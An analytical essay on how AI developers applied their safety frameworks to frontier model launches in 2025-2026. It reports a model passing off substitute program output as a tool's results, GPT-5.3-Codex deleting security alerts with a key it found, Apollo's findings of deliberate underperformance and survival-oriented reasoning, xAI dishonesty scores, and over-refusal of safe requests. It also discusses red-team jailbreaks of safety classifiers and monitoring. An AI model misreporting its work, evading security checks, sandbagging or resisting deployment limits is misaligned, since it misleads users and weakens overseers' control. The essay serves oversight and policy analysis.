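Version 2.2 of the RSP took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before Opus 4 came out, and narrowed the range of threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

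Anthropic called this "a minor revision, amending a footnote" on its policy updates page. But on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on a copy of an article from the newsletter Obsolete wrote that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements. The article's author replied that the change was "a more significant walkback" than Obsolete had reported.

Anthropic explained in the changelog that the danger it had in mind requires many people to have an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them from the security standard would barely affect the risk. The other threshold that required ASL-3 security was the automation of AI research, where Anthropic's main worry was sabotage by the AI system itself.

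This reply is only partly convincing. A single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. In the activation report, Anthropic warned that stolen weights would allow the persistent, unrestricted use that most concerned it. But the approval rule for access to the weights gives some protection against dishonest employees, even though the standard no longer requires a defence against those with the most privileged access.

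The timing of the edit is the more serious problem. The edit affected the launch only if Anthropic could not have met the earlier standard by launch day. In that case, it spared Anthropic from having to choose between equivalent interim measures and a restricted release. Anthropic has not published evidence that would settle whether it could have met the standard in time.

### The promise to define ASL-4

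In its first RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that on reaching one level it would already know how to recognise the next. On the day Opus 4 launched, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released the model without fulfilling this commitment.

A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original commitment also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was nearing a threshold, and that the new policy lacked them.

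The word "quietly" is too strong, because Anthropic had recorded the change in the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025. It explained that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and that it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Obsolete updated its article to note that a marked-up copy of the policy also discussed the change. One forum reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had only treated Opus 4 as if the model had reached ASL-3. That defence is weak, because a company in doubt about one threshold has just as much reason to prepare for the next.

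The practical question is whether Anthropic could tell that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. For biology, the higher threshold concerned substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic concluded that the model was far below it, on three kinds of evidence:

- A biosecurity expert spent two days with the model and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.
- On questions about creative biological engineering, it averaged 0.45 against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7, a difference within the margin of error.
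- In four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the level that would cause concern.

The evidence is consistent, but the creative biology test had no clear pass mark, and Anthropic did not treat it as a strong reason to rule out ASL-4. Anthropic also warned that comparing each model with the last can hide a gradual approach to a threshold. Tests with pass marks set in advance would have guarded against that, so Anthropic lost a useful safeguard when it dropped the promise, even if its conclusion about Opus 4 was right.

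### How Anthropic classified later models

Anthropic had kept open the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests cleared it. Instead, ASL-3 became normal for its stronger models. Later in 2025, it released Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, which moved the Sonnet line up from ASL-2 within a few months. It released Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that it considered weaker, under ASL-2.

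The tests changed too. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum* lists biological tests to rule out ASL-4, followed by some additional tests for ASL-3. For a later model, Anthropic ran a virology trial with human participants aimed at ASL-4 and worked with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on attacks at the same level. Once ASL-3 was in place, Anthropic mainly had to decide whether a model could substantially help experts.

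Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) then moved the discussion of ASLs to an appendix. The company's risk reporting still describes ASL-2 and ASL-3 as levels of protection, for example in the appendices to its report on catastrophic risk. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026. By then, it classified new Claude models against the two chemical and biological thresholds in its July 2026 policy, and there was no ASL-4 to assign.

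### The four questions applied to Opus 4

The framework's text called for ASL-3 protections once Anthropic had concluded that it could not clear Claude Opus 4 for launch under ASL-2. But the policy left that conclusion to two executives, who took the more cautious reading. They could have justified an ASL-2 launch by citing the planning trial, where Opus 4 stayed within the acceptable range, and outsiders would have struggled to prove them wrong.

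The ASL-3 protections required computing power and security staff, and they blocked some legitimate requests. Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether this was a large burden for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic did not withhold the model, so this case counts as added safeguards, near the weaker end of the range of effects.

The RSP probably affected how early and how thoroughly Anthropic protected Opus 4 more than whether it did so at all. The best comparison is Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in the same month and to the same market. Fear of lawsuits or bad headlines applied to both models, yet only Opus 4 received ASL-3 protections, because Anthropic could not rule out that it had reached the threshold. This is some evidence that the threshold mattered, but not strong evidence, because Anthropic had planned the protections only for its most advanced model, and the extra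 computing costs would have mattered more on a cheaper one. Anthropic's staff also believed the danger was real. The chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that someone might use the model to try to make something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", as Obsolete reported. People who believe this would probably have wanted some kind of biology filter even without an RSP, but they would have had less reason to build it alongside more than 100 security controls and have both ready for the same launch.

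Outsiders can test the classifiers by attacking them, and Anthropic pays some people to do so. They can't inspect the security controls, and Anthropic withholds some of its biological thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish. The account of how Anthropic made the decision also comes from the company, which published it at launch. Its admission that it chose the protections before it had tested the model is more credible than the rest, because Anthropic would have looked better if it had said that test results led it to apply the protections under its framework.

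## Precautionary biology classifications at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On 18 June 2025, about four weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI announced that it would soon face a similar decision. It wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology. Fortune (2025) reported that some models would reach OpenAI's "highest risk tier", although OpenAI's Critical tier is higher than High.

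OpenAI published the post a month before the first decision it anticipated, so it could not have written the post to justify that decision afterwards. The post described the safeguards OpenAI was preparing: training models to withhold step-by-step laboratory help, blocking unsafe answers automatically, banning users who seek weapons, and protecting the model weights. OpenAI added that a High classification could mean delaying a release, limiting who can use a model or turning off some features, "even if it disappoints users".

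OpenAI also disclosed that it was already running early versions of these safeguards on several models, including o3, which it had placed below High. It had used these early deployments to improve the filters and fix problems in how its staff reviewed suspicious conversations. This was sensible preparation, but it also shows that OpenAI was willing to run biology filters on a model its framework did not require it to protect.

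### A small step from a model near the threshold

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The model belonged to the same family as o3 and combined the abilities of two existing products: deep research, which searches and reads many sources, and Operator, which uses a web browser. It could also run code in a terminal.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the launch as High anyway because its previous models had been close to the threshold and ChatGPT agent was slightly better. It reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold even if no single one looked decisive. Anthropic had warned of the same problem when it compared Opus 4 with its predecessor.

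The test results fit this description. OpenAI ran most of the biology tests on a version of the model trained not to refuse requests.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with browsing also scored above 20% at every stage |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | No better than earlier models | All the models, even the older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40% |
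| 108 questions on correcting faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert (42%) and the expert consensus (54%) |
| Multiple-choice questions on unpublished, hands-on knowledge | Between 63% and 80% | 63% is the 80th percentile of PhD experts, and 80% is the expert consensus |
| 10 biology questions that need an extensive literature search | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |

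ChatGPT agent scored close to o3 on most of these tests. The clearest gain was in finding information. Eight staff members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model and found it roughly as good as o3 on tasks that did not require many sources, but better on tasks that did. They thought this gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. Two virologists among them noted that it could find obscure publications and combine background knowledge, experimental design and protocols in a single conversation.

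Other results were less impressive. When the model could not install a protein design tool, it wrote substitute programs and reported their output as if it came from the tool. The product also appeared to change during SecureBio's testing. After that, the model answered in about 15 seconds instead of doing long research, and it scored below o3. Those scores probably understate its ability.

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They expected the model to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience most. They thought undergraduates would still lack practical skill and judgment, and the model made errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. These findings fit poorly with a High classification, which concerns novices. However,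 the experts also thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice, and short tests can't measure persistence.

### What the framework required

Anthropic's policy required stricter protections for any model that staff could not clear. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to take account of the uncertainty in its tests, but it does not specify what should happen if a model's status is still unclear at launch.

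One clause in OpenAI's framework comes close to requiring a precautionary classification. If a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI must start work on the matching safeguards before it formally determines whether the model has crossed it. But the clause doesn't require the safeguards, such as a filter, to be working at launch. The Safety Advisory Group could therefore have found that ChatGPT agent was still below High, and OpenAI could have released it without breaking its own rules.

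Outsiders would have struggled to challenge such a finding. AI Lab Watch had observed that the framework doesn't detail its capability tests. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores in advance for its automated tests, but the system card compares the model with human experts and doesn't state which scores would have indicated a High classification.

The framework mattered more once the group had recommended treating the model as High. OpenAI then needed a report on its safeguards and a finding that they sufficiently minimised the risk before it could deploy the model. Without the framework, a cautious company might only have added a filter. OpenAI also went further than the High threshold required by guarding against a second danger its advisers had identified, that the model might help experts create, modify and use known threats.

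### The safeguards and the attacks on them

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to avoid giving detailed instructions for research with both peaceful and dangerous uses. It then added two layers of automated monitoring to all of the product's traffic. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model determines whether the user may see the flagged answer.

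OpenAI set these filters to catch as much as possible, even if that meant wrongly blocking some safe answers. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content, and 74% of what it flagged was biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 65% of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags could be quite different in ordinary use, and OpenAI published no figure for it.

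Several groups attacked the system before launch:

- Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions. Sixteen of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. Another 25 were cases where the model had refused too much.
- FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, none of which defeated every layer. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It still found ChatGPT agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested.
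- The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds. It had unusual access, including to the monitors' private reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policy.

The British institute's work is the best evidence that the process led OpenAI to change the product. It found seven methods that reliably got past the safeguards on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all of them. The institute had not yet tested the updated system when OpenAI published the system card, so there was only OpenAI's word that the patches worked. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had early access, but the card does not report its findings separately.

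OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, could give novices dangerous help. People with technical backgrounds outside biology took one-hour quizzes about producing anthrax and abrin, a plant poison, using either ordinary internet resources alone or those resources plus the agent. Average scores on abrin were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax they were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. The study was large enough to detect only a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations. Its results make an effect of that size unlikely but don't rule out a smaller benefit. Because participants used the version with safeguards, the results provide little evidence about what the model could do without them.

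### What changed at launch

The system card mentions no delay, and OpenAI had not published a planned launch date to check this against. OpenAI did switch off the product's memory and restrict the terminal's network access at launch, but this was to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model on a web page, rather than to reduce biological risk.

The High classification narrowed the product in one way, by limiting the public to general answers to riskier biology questions while OpenAI was still building a programme to give vetted researchers fuller ones. This was a real loss for working virologists without access to that programme, but most customers would not have noticed it.

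Like the launch of Opus 4, this was therefore a case of added safeguards. ChatGPT agent would likely have had some protection without the classification, since o3 already had filters. The classification probably added a stricter standard and more testing. On the red team's hardest prompts, the trained model alone answered safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, which OpenAI had not classified as High. The gap suggests that the classification helped, but it doesn't measure by how much because the two models differ in other ways.

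### From precaution to default

Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent". It repeated almost word for word that it lacked definitive evidence. The precaution now covered one of the company's main models as well as the agent.

OpenAI kept its faster "Instant" models outside the High category for biology until May 2026, when it began treating GPT-5.5 Instant as High (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). With GPT-5.6, it treated all three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. By then, a High classification in biology did little to help customers distinguish one new OpenAI model from another.

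OpenAI's stated grounds for the High classification also changed. In July 2025 the company said only that it could not be sure whether the threshold had been met. It later reported that the biology evaluations for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life sciences model built from GPT-5.5, "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below Critical. A specialised biology model is the most likely to cross a biology threshold, so this finding doesn't show that every earlier High model had crossed it too. It does make the 2025 precaution look more like an early response than an unnecessary one.

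The Preparedness Framework encourages routine High labels, which can still bring real safeguards. OpenAI expects most launches to reuse existing safeguards with little new testing, and the framework covers a new deployment only if it might cross a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not already address. Reuse means each later classification takes little work, but it also makes the tenth High label much weaker evidence of a changed decision than the first.

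Reusing safeguards is also risky, because a filter that works on one model may fail on a more capable one or on a product with different tools. OpenAI said it had adapted the safeguards for GPT-5.6 to each model's capabilities. The High label remains a working safeguard if that means testing against new attacks and fixing the weaknesses found, as it did for ChatGPT agent, but critics would be right to call the label a formality if OpenAI merely copies the old report.

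### Google DeepMind's alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind reached a similar point two weeks after ChatGPT agent launched. Under its framework, the company runs early-warning tests with an "alert threshold", which a model should reach before it reaches the Critical Capability Level itself. For CBRN weapons, a model reaches that level if it significantly assists someone with few resources and substantially increases their ability to cause mass casualties.

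Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, placed the model at the alert threshold. Deep Think was a version of Gemini 2.5 that explored several lines of reasoning in parallel. The company had not determined whether the model had reached the full level, and listed the result as "More evaluation needed" in the results table. It launched the model with additional protections as a precaution.

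The main reason for the alert was the judgment of 15 experts, eight from the company and seven from outside. They worked through what an attacker with few resources would need and estimated how much Deep Think would improve the chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that it would help substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Deep Think also scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry benchmark the company reported.

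Google DeepMind's evidence against the classification resembled OpenAI's. The model did not consistently get an attacker through all the most difficult steps, and outside testers found errors in its output that only an expert would notice. The testers' results were still interim when the model launched.

Google DeepMind responded with filters, per-user usage limits and monitoring. Software and then human reviewers checked past conversations, and the reviewers could close abusive accounts. Staff wrote a safety case, a structured argument that the protections were adequate. An internal council reviewed it before launch, which the company described as a step under its framework. Google DeepMind did not publish the safety case or any figures on how well the filters resisted attack, so outsiders learned much less about these protections than about those for ChatGPT agent.

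Google DeepMind did not change its security for the model's weights after the alert, saying its measures already matched the level its framework recommends for this threshold. The card doesn't mention a delay. It reports that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and was 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at following instructions while remaining safe, but it doesn't attribute these results to the weapons filters.

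Gemini 2.5 Pro had earlier triggered Google DeepMind's alert for assistance with cyberattacks, and Deep Think remained at that alert. The company judged that neither model had reached the full level, and it responded by adding protections and testing more often. A warning stage like this gives a company time to prepare, but it also lets a model remain there indefinitely. Later in 2025, the company began to report such results at greater length, in documents such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

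Three leading companies had now added biology-related protections within about ten weeks, which makes comparing them less useful than usual. They may have responded independently to models of similar ability. Once one company had acted, the others may also have found the burden easier to accept or inaction harder to explain. Their frameworks differed in how firmly they required the step, but the outcomes were similar, which suggests that the wording of the rules was not the main cause.

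### A trial with 153 novices

While OpenAI and Google DeepMind were making these decisions, researchers in Massachusetts were running a randomized laboratory trial of whether AI models help novices, which both companies lacked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half were randomly given access to AI models and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Participants worked in a physical laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions from late June to late August 2025.

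Participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a modified virus that makes cells glow green. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

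Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

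Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

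The trial casts doubt on the written tests behind the classifications. Models that outscored experts on virology questions did not make novices competent in the laboratory, so any expectation in 2025 that such models would let most novices make a virus was wrong. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Safeguards can't explain the poor result, because the researchers used models without safety classifiers.

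The companies, however, had said only that they could not rule out meaningful help, and a trial with nine successes can't rule it out either. The split of four successes with AI and five without is about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds of success. A reader who had given a doubling a 30% chance and no effect a 70% chance should lower the first figure to about 15% after seeing this result. That is a substantial drop, but it leaves a risk that a company could reasonably act to reduce.

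Whether it should pay depends on the cost of being wrong in each direction. A safeguard is worth having if

probability that the model is dangerous > cost of the safeguard / harm it would prevent if the model is dangerous

As a hypothetical example, a filter that costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of expected harm is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. The reader who lowered their estimate from 30% to 15% would still keep the filter. But this argument can justify any precaution if the estimated harm is large enough. It supports the 2025 decisions mainly because the safeguards imposed a fairly small burden. No delays were reported, and the safeguards mostly affected biologists.

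The trial also measured something narrower than the threat the companies had in mind. It recorded the average effect on paid volunteers, who had four hours of training in using AI and could work on the tasks only during sessions, whereas an attack needs only one unusually persistent person. However, the researchers removed some of the hardest obstacles a real attacker would face by supplying the laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

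The study also did not directly test the models in question. Participants could use o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, but the paper does not mention ChatGPT agent or Deep Think. GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August, about two weeks before the study ended. The strongest finding about ChatGPT agent was that it was good at searching the literature, which might help people choose materials and find protocols but would probably help less with keeping cells alive.

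When the result appeared in February 2026, OpenAI had already moved on to stronger models than those of mid-2025. If it had still been selling only the older models, the result would have been a good reason to reconsider the precaution. When a trial takes eight weeks to run and six more months to publish, companies will usually have replaced the models it tested by the time the results appear, so they have to rely on faster, cruder tests when deciding whether to protect a new model.

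## Disputes over which safeguards a threshold requires

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and works through long tasks on a computer. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company was not sure the model had reached that threshold. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California law, by leaving out one of the safeguards that came with the High label.

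### What OpenAI did under the High label

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), as it had for ChatGPT agent, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out. It relied on three kinds of test: hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on simulated computer networks. OpenAI regards strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for High, and every earlier model had fallen short on at least one.

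GPT-5.3-Codex improved most clearly on the simulated networks, where it completed 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts. Its score on the web flaws was 90%, up from its predecessor's 87%, and the two models scored the same on the puzzles. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI could have cited that result to keep the model below High, so the High classification was a precaution.

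The classification brought new safeguards against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and copied the two-layer monitoring it had built for biology. It also began to track risky behaviour by account and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. These measures burdened legitimate users. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model in the second layer caught 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct.

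OpenAI launched the model knowing that attackers could get past the reasoning model. Testers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, and the UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that its testers' jailbreaks should not block the release and promised to fix them afterwards. Before launching ChatGPT agent seven months earlier, it had reported patching all seven universal attacks the institute had found. In 2026, OpenAI argued that jailbreaks were hard to find and that account monitoring would still catch many of the people who used one. That may be right, but the framework's requirement to "sufficiently" minimise the risk was loose enough to allow either approach.

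### The missing safeguard

The Midas Project's complaint concerned misalignment safeguards. Unlike misuse safeguards, which protect against customers who misuse the model, these protect against the model itself in case it pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to an outside server. A model that is good at hacking could do either from inside the company, where staff use it every day, often with fewer restrictions than the public.

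The dispute was over the Preparedness Framework's extra requirement for High cyber models, which concerns large-scale use by OpenAI's own staff. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, AI Lab Watch listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the measures required for a High cyber model, but qualified that item with "probably".

In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI described the duty more narrowly. In a note near the end, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needed misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to make this clearer in future versions.

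Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, five days after GPT-5.3-Codex launched. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had triggered the duty but had not put the safeguards in place, and that if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was "confident in our compliance" with the law, and that the model had gone through the full testing and governance process without showing long-range autonomy.

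Outside readers mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous rather than admitting it had not followed its plan, and that after reading the documents "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. But Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, and Calvin, Mowshowitz and Adler are all frequent critics of OpenAI. The best evidence for their view is AI Lab Watch's summary, because it came before the dispute. However, the word "probably" in that summary also gives OpenAI some support, because it shows that a careful and critical reader was already slightly unsure.

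The timing counts against OpenAI. The wording had been in place since April 2025, and OpenAI published its correction on the day it launched the first model the duty could apply to. This could be an honest mistake, since people often discover that a rule is badly drafted when they first have to use it, but OpenAI could have amended the framework before the launch. Because it did both at once, outsiders could not tell whether the change was a clarification or an exemption.

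### Whether the model lacked autonomy

The rule OpenAI says it intended is reasonable policy. A model that can break into a server but loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage, so requiring expensive protection against it would do little good.

OpenAI then had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

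OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy, which it also could not properly measure. If OpenAI had taken the same precaution with autonomy, it would have needed misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

A company could defend this difference on grounds of probability. Suppose, for illustration, that it thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is High in cybersecurity and, if it is, a 20% chance that it also has long-range autonomy. On the Midas Project's reading, the model has a 50% chance of needing misalignment safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, which also requires long-range autonomy, the chance is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The company could decide that a 50% chance justifies a precaution but a 10% chance does not. However, OpenAI published no estimate of its own, and without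 good tests it would have struggled to produce one.

The system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress through the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of work on hard cyber tasks. In one scenario, the model set off security alerts that prevented it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alert system, and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had not intended this to be possible and fixed the flaw. The model then kept trying similar methods without success.

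Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave the model a mean score of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The model also scored higher than human practitioners. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being unable to do harm. Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment.

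Apollo's sabotage tasks were short, and Apollo had told GPT-5.3-Codex to carry them out. It found low rates of covert deception overall. In Irregular's tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions. None of these results shows that the model could run a secret campaign inside a company for weeks. OpenAI could reasonably think that the model probably lacked the dangerous kind of autonomy, but the evidence was too thin to rule it out.

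OpenAI had begun monitoring its models' internal use about five months before the launch, and by February the system covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it examined the model's actions only after they had happened. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment. OpenAI therefore could not argue that the monitoring satisfied the duty, and its defence depended entirely on the duty not applying.

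The High label led OpenAI to release the product with more monitoring and identity checks. The framework had less influence over what OpenAI did inside the company, where the broader reading would have required protection that OpenAI had not finished building. OpenAI chose the narrower reading. Critics who expect companies to comply only on paper would predict this choice, although outsiders could not distinguish it from a drafting error. OpenAI has not said how much longer it would have had to wait to meet the broader standard.

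### A numerical rule at xAI

The August 2025 framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, contains a more precise rule that might seem to prevent such arguments. As Gallagher describes it, xAI could not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states to be true.

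One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that Gallagher reports scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. The threshold set a limit on dishonesty, but which models it covered was open to dispute.

xAI's reason has some merit. People mostly ask a coding model for code, and they seldom press it to defend a false statement. But on Gallagher's account the limit came with no exception for coding models, and xAI gave its reason when the first awkward result arrived. Gallagher also argues that the risk of losing control is greater with a model that acts on its own than with one that only talks. Dishonesty matters in coding too, because a programmer may rely on the model's report that it has tested a change or left a file alone.

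xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a rate of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it only makes sense as a dishonesty rate, since the article places it just below a limit on lying. The result met the rule by a very small margin. On a test with 1,000 questions, a measured rate of 49% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily have been above 50%.

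This second release could be evidence that the rule worked. If xAI retrained the model to bring its score below the limit, the framework changed the product, even if only slightly. If the model scored 49% without such retraining, the framework had no effect. Outsiders would need the scores of earlier versions to tell which happened. They would also want to know whether xAI had made the model more honest in general or only better at the test.

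### What SB 53 changes

When xAI released these two models, a company that broke its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a month before GPT-5.3-Codex came out. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, and it prohibits misleading statements about their compliance. Nolan reports that the law defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

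The penalties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large developer can be liable if it:

- fails to publish or submit a required document
- makes a prohibited misleading statement
- fails to report a safety incident as required
- fails to comply with its own framework

The penalty for each violation depends on how serious it is, up to $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The Midas Project can complain in public, but it can't sue OpenAI under this section, and neither can a customer or an employee.

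The section does not define what counts as one violation. If releasing a model without a required safeguard is one violation, OpenAI could have been fined at most $1 million over GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher points out that OpenAI was valued at $730 billion, more than 700,000 times that amount. If each day or each deployment counts separately, the fine could be much larger. Even so, a finding that OpenAI had broken the law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

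A court would also have to decide what an ambiguous framework means. In contract disputes, judges often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it, which would help the Midas Project. But when the state seeks to punish someone, they often interpret it in favour of the accused, which would help OpenAI. No court has decided which approach applies to a document that a company writes for itself and the state then enforces.

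The law could also encourage companies to promise less, because the Attorney General can enforce a precise rule more easily than a vague one. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, so long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. Some companies have since written separate documents for the law, and Gallagher considers Anthropic's much thinner than its voluntary policy.

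### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by late November 2026. When the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

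California subpoenaed OpenAI for information after the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice announced the subpoena at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

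That allegation resembles a breach that SB 53 penalises, but Bonta sued under other laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one for unfair competition and one for public nuisance. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, a small fraction of the maximum under SB 53, and court orders that would change how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's penalty section provides only for a fine, which may explain the choice. The unfair competition claim also lets the state rely on misleading statements to the public, without proving what an unclear sentence in a framework required.

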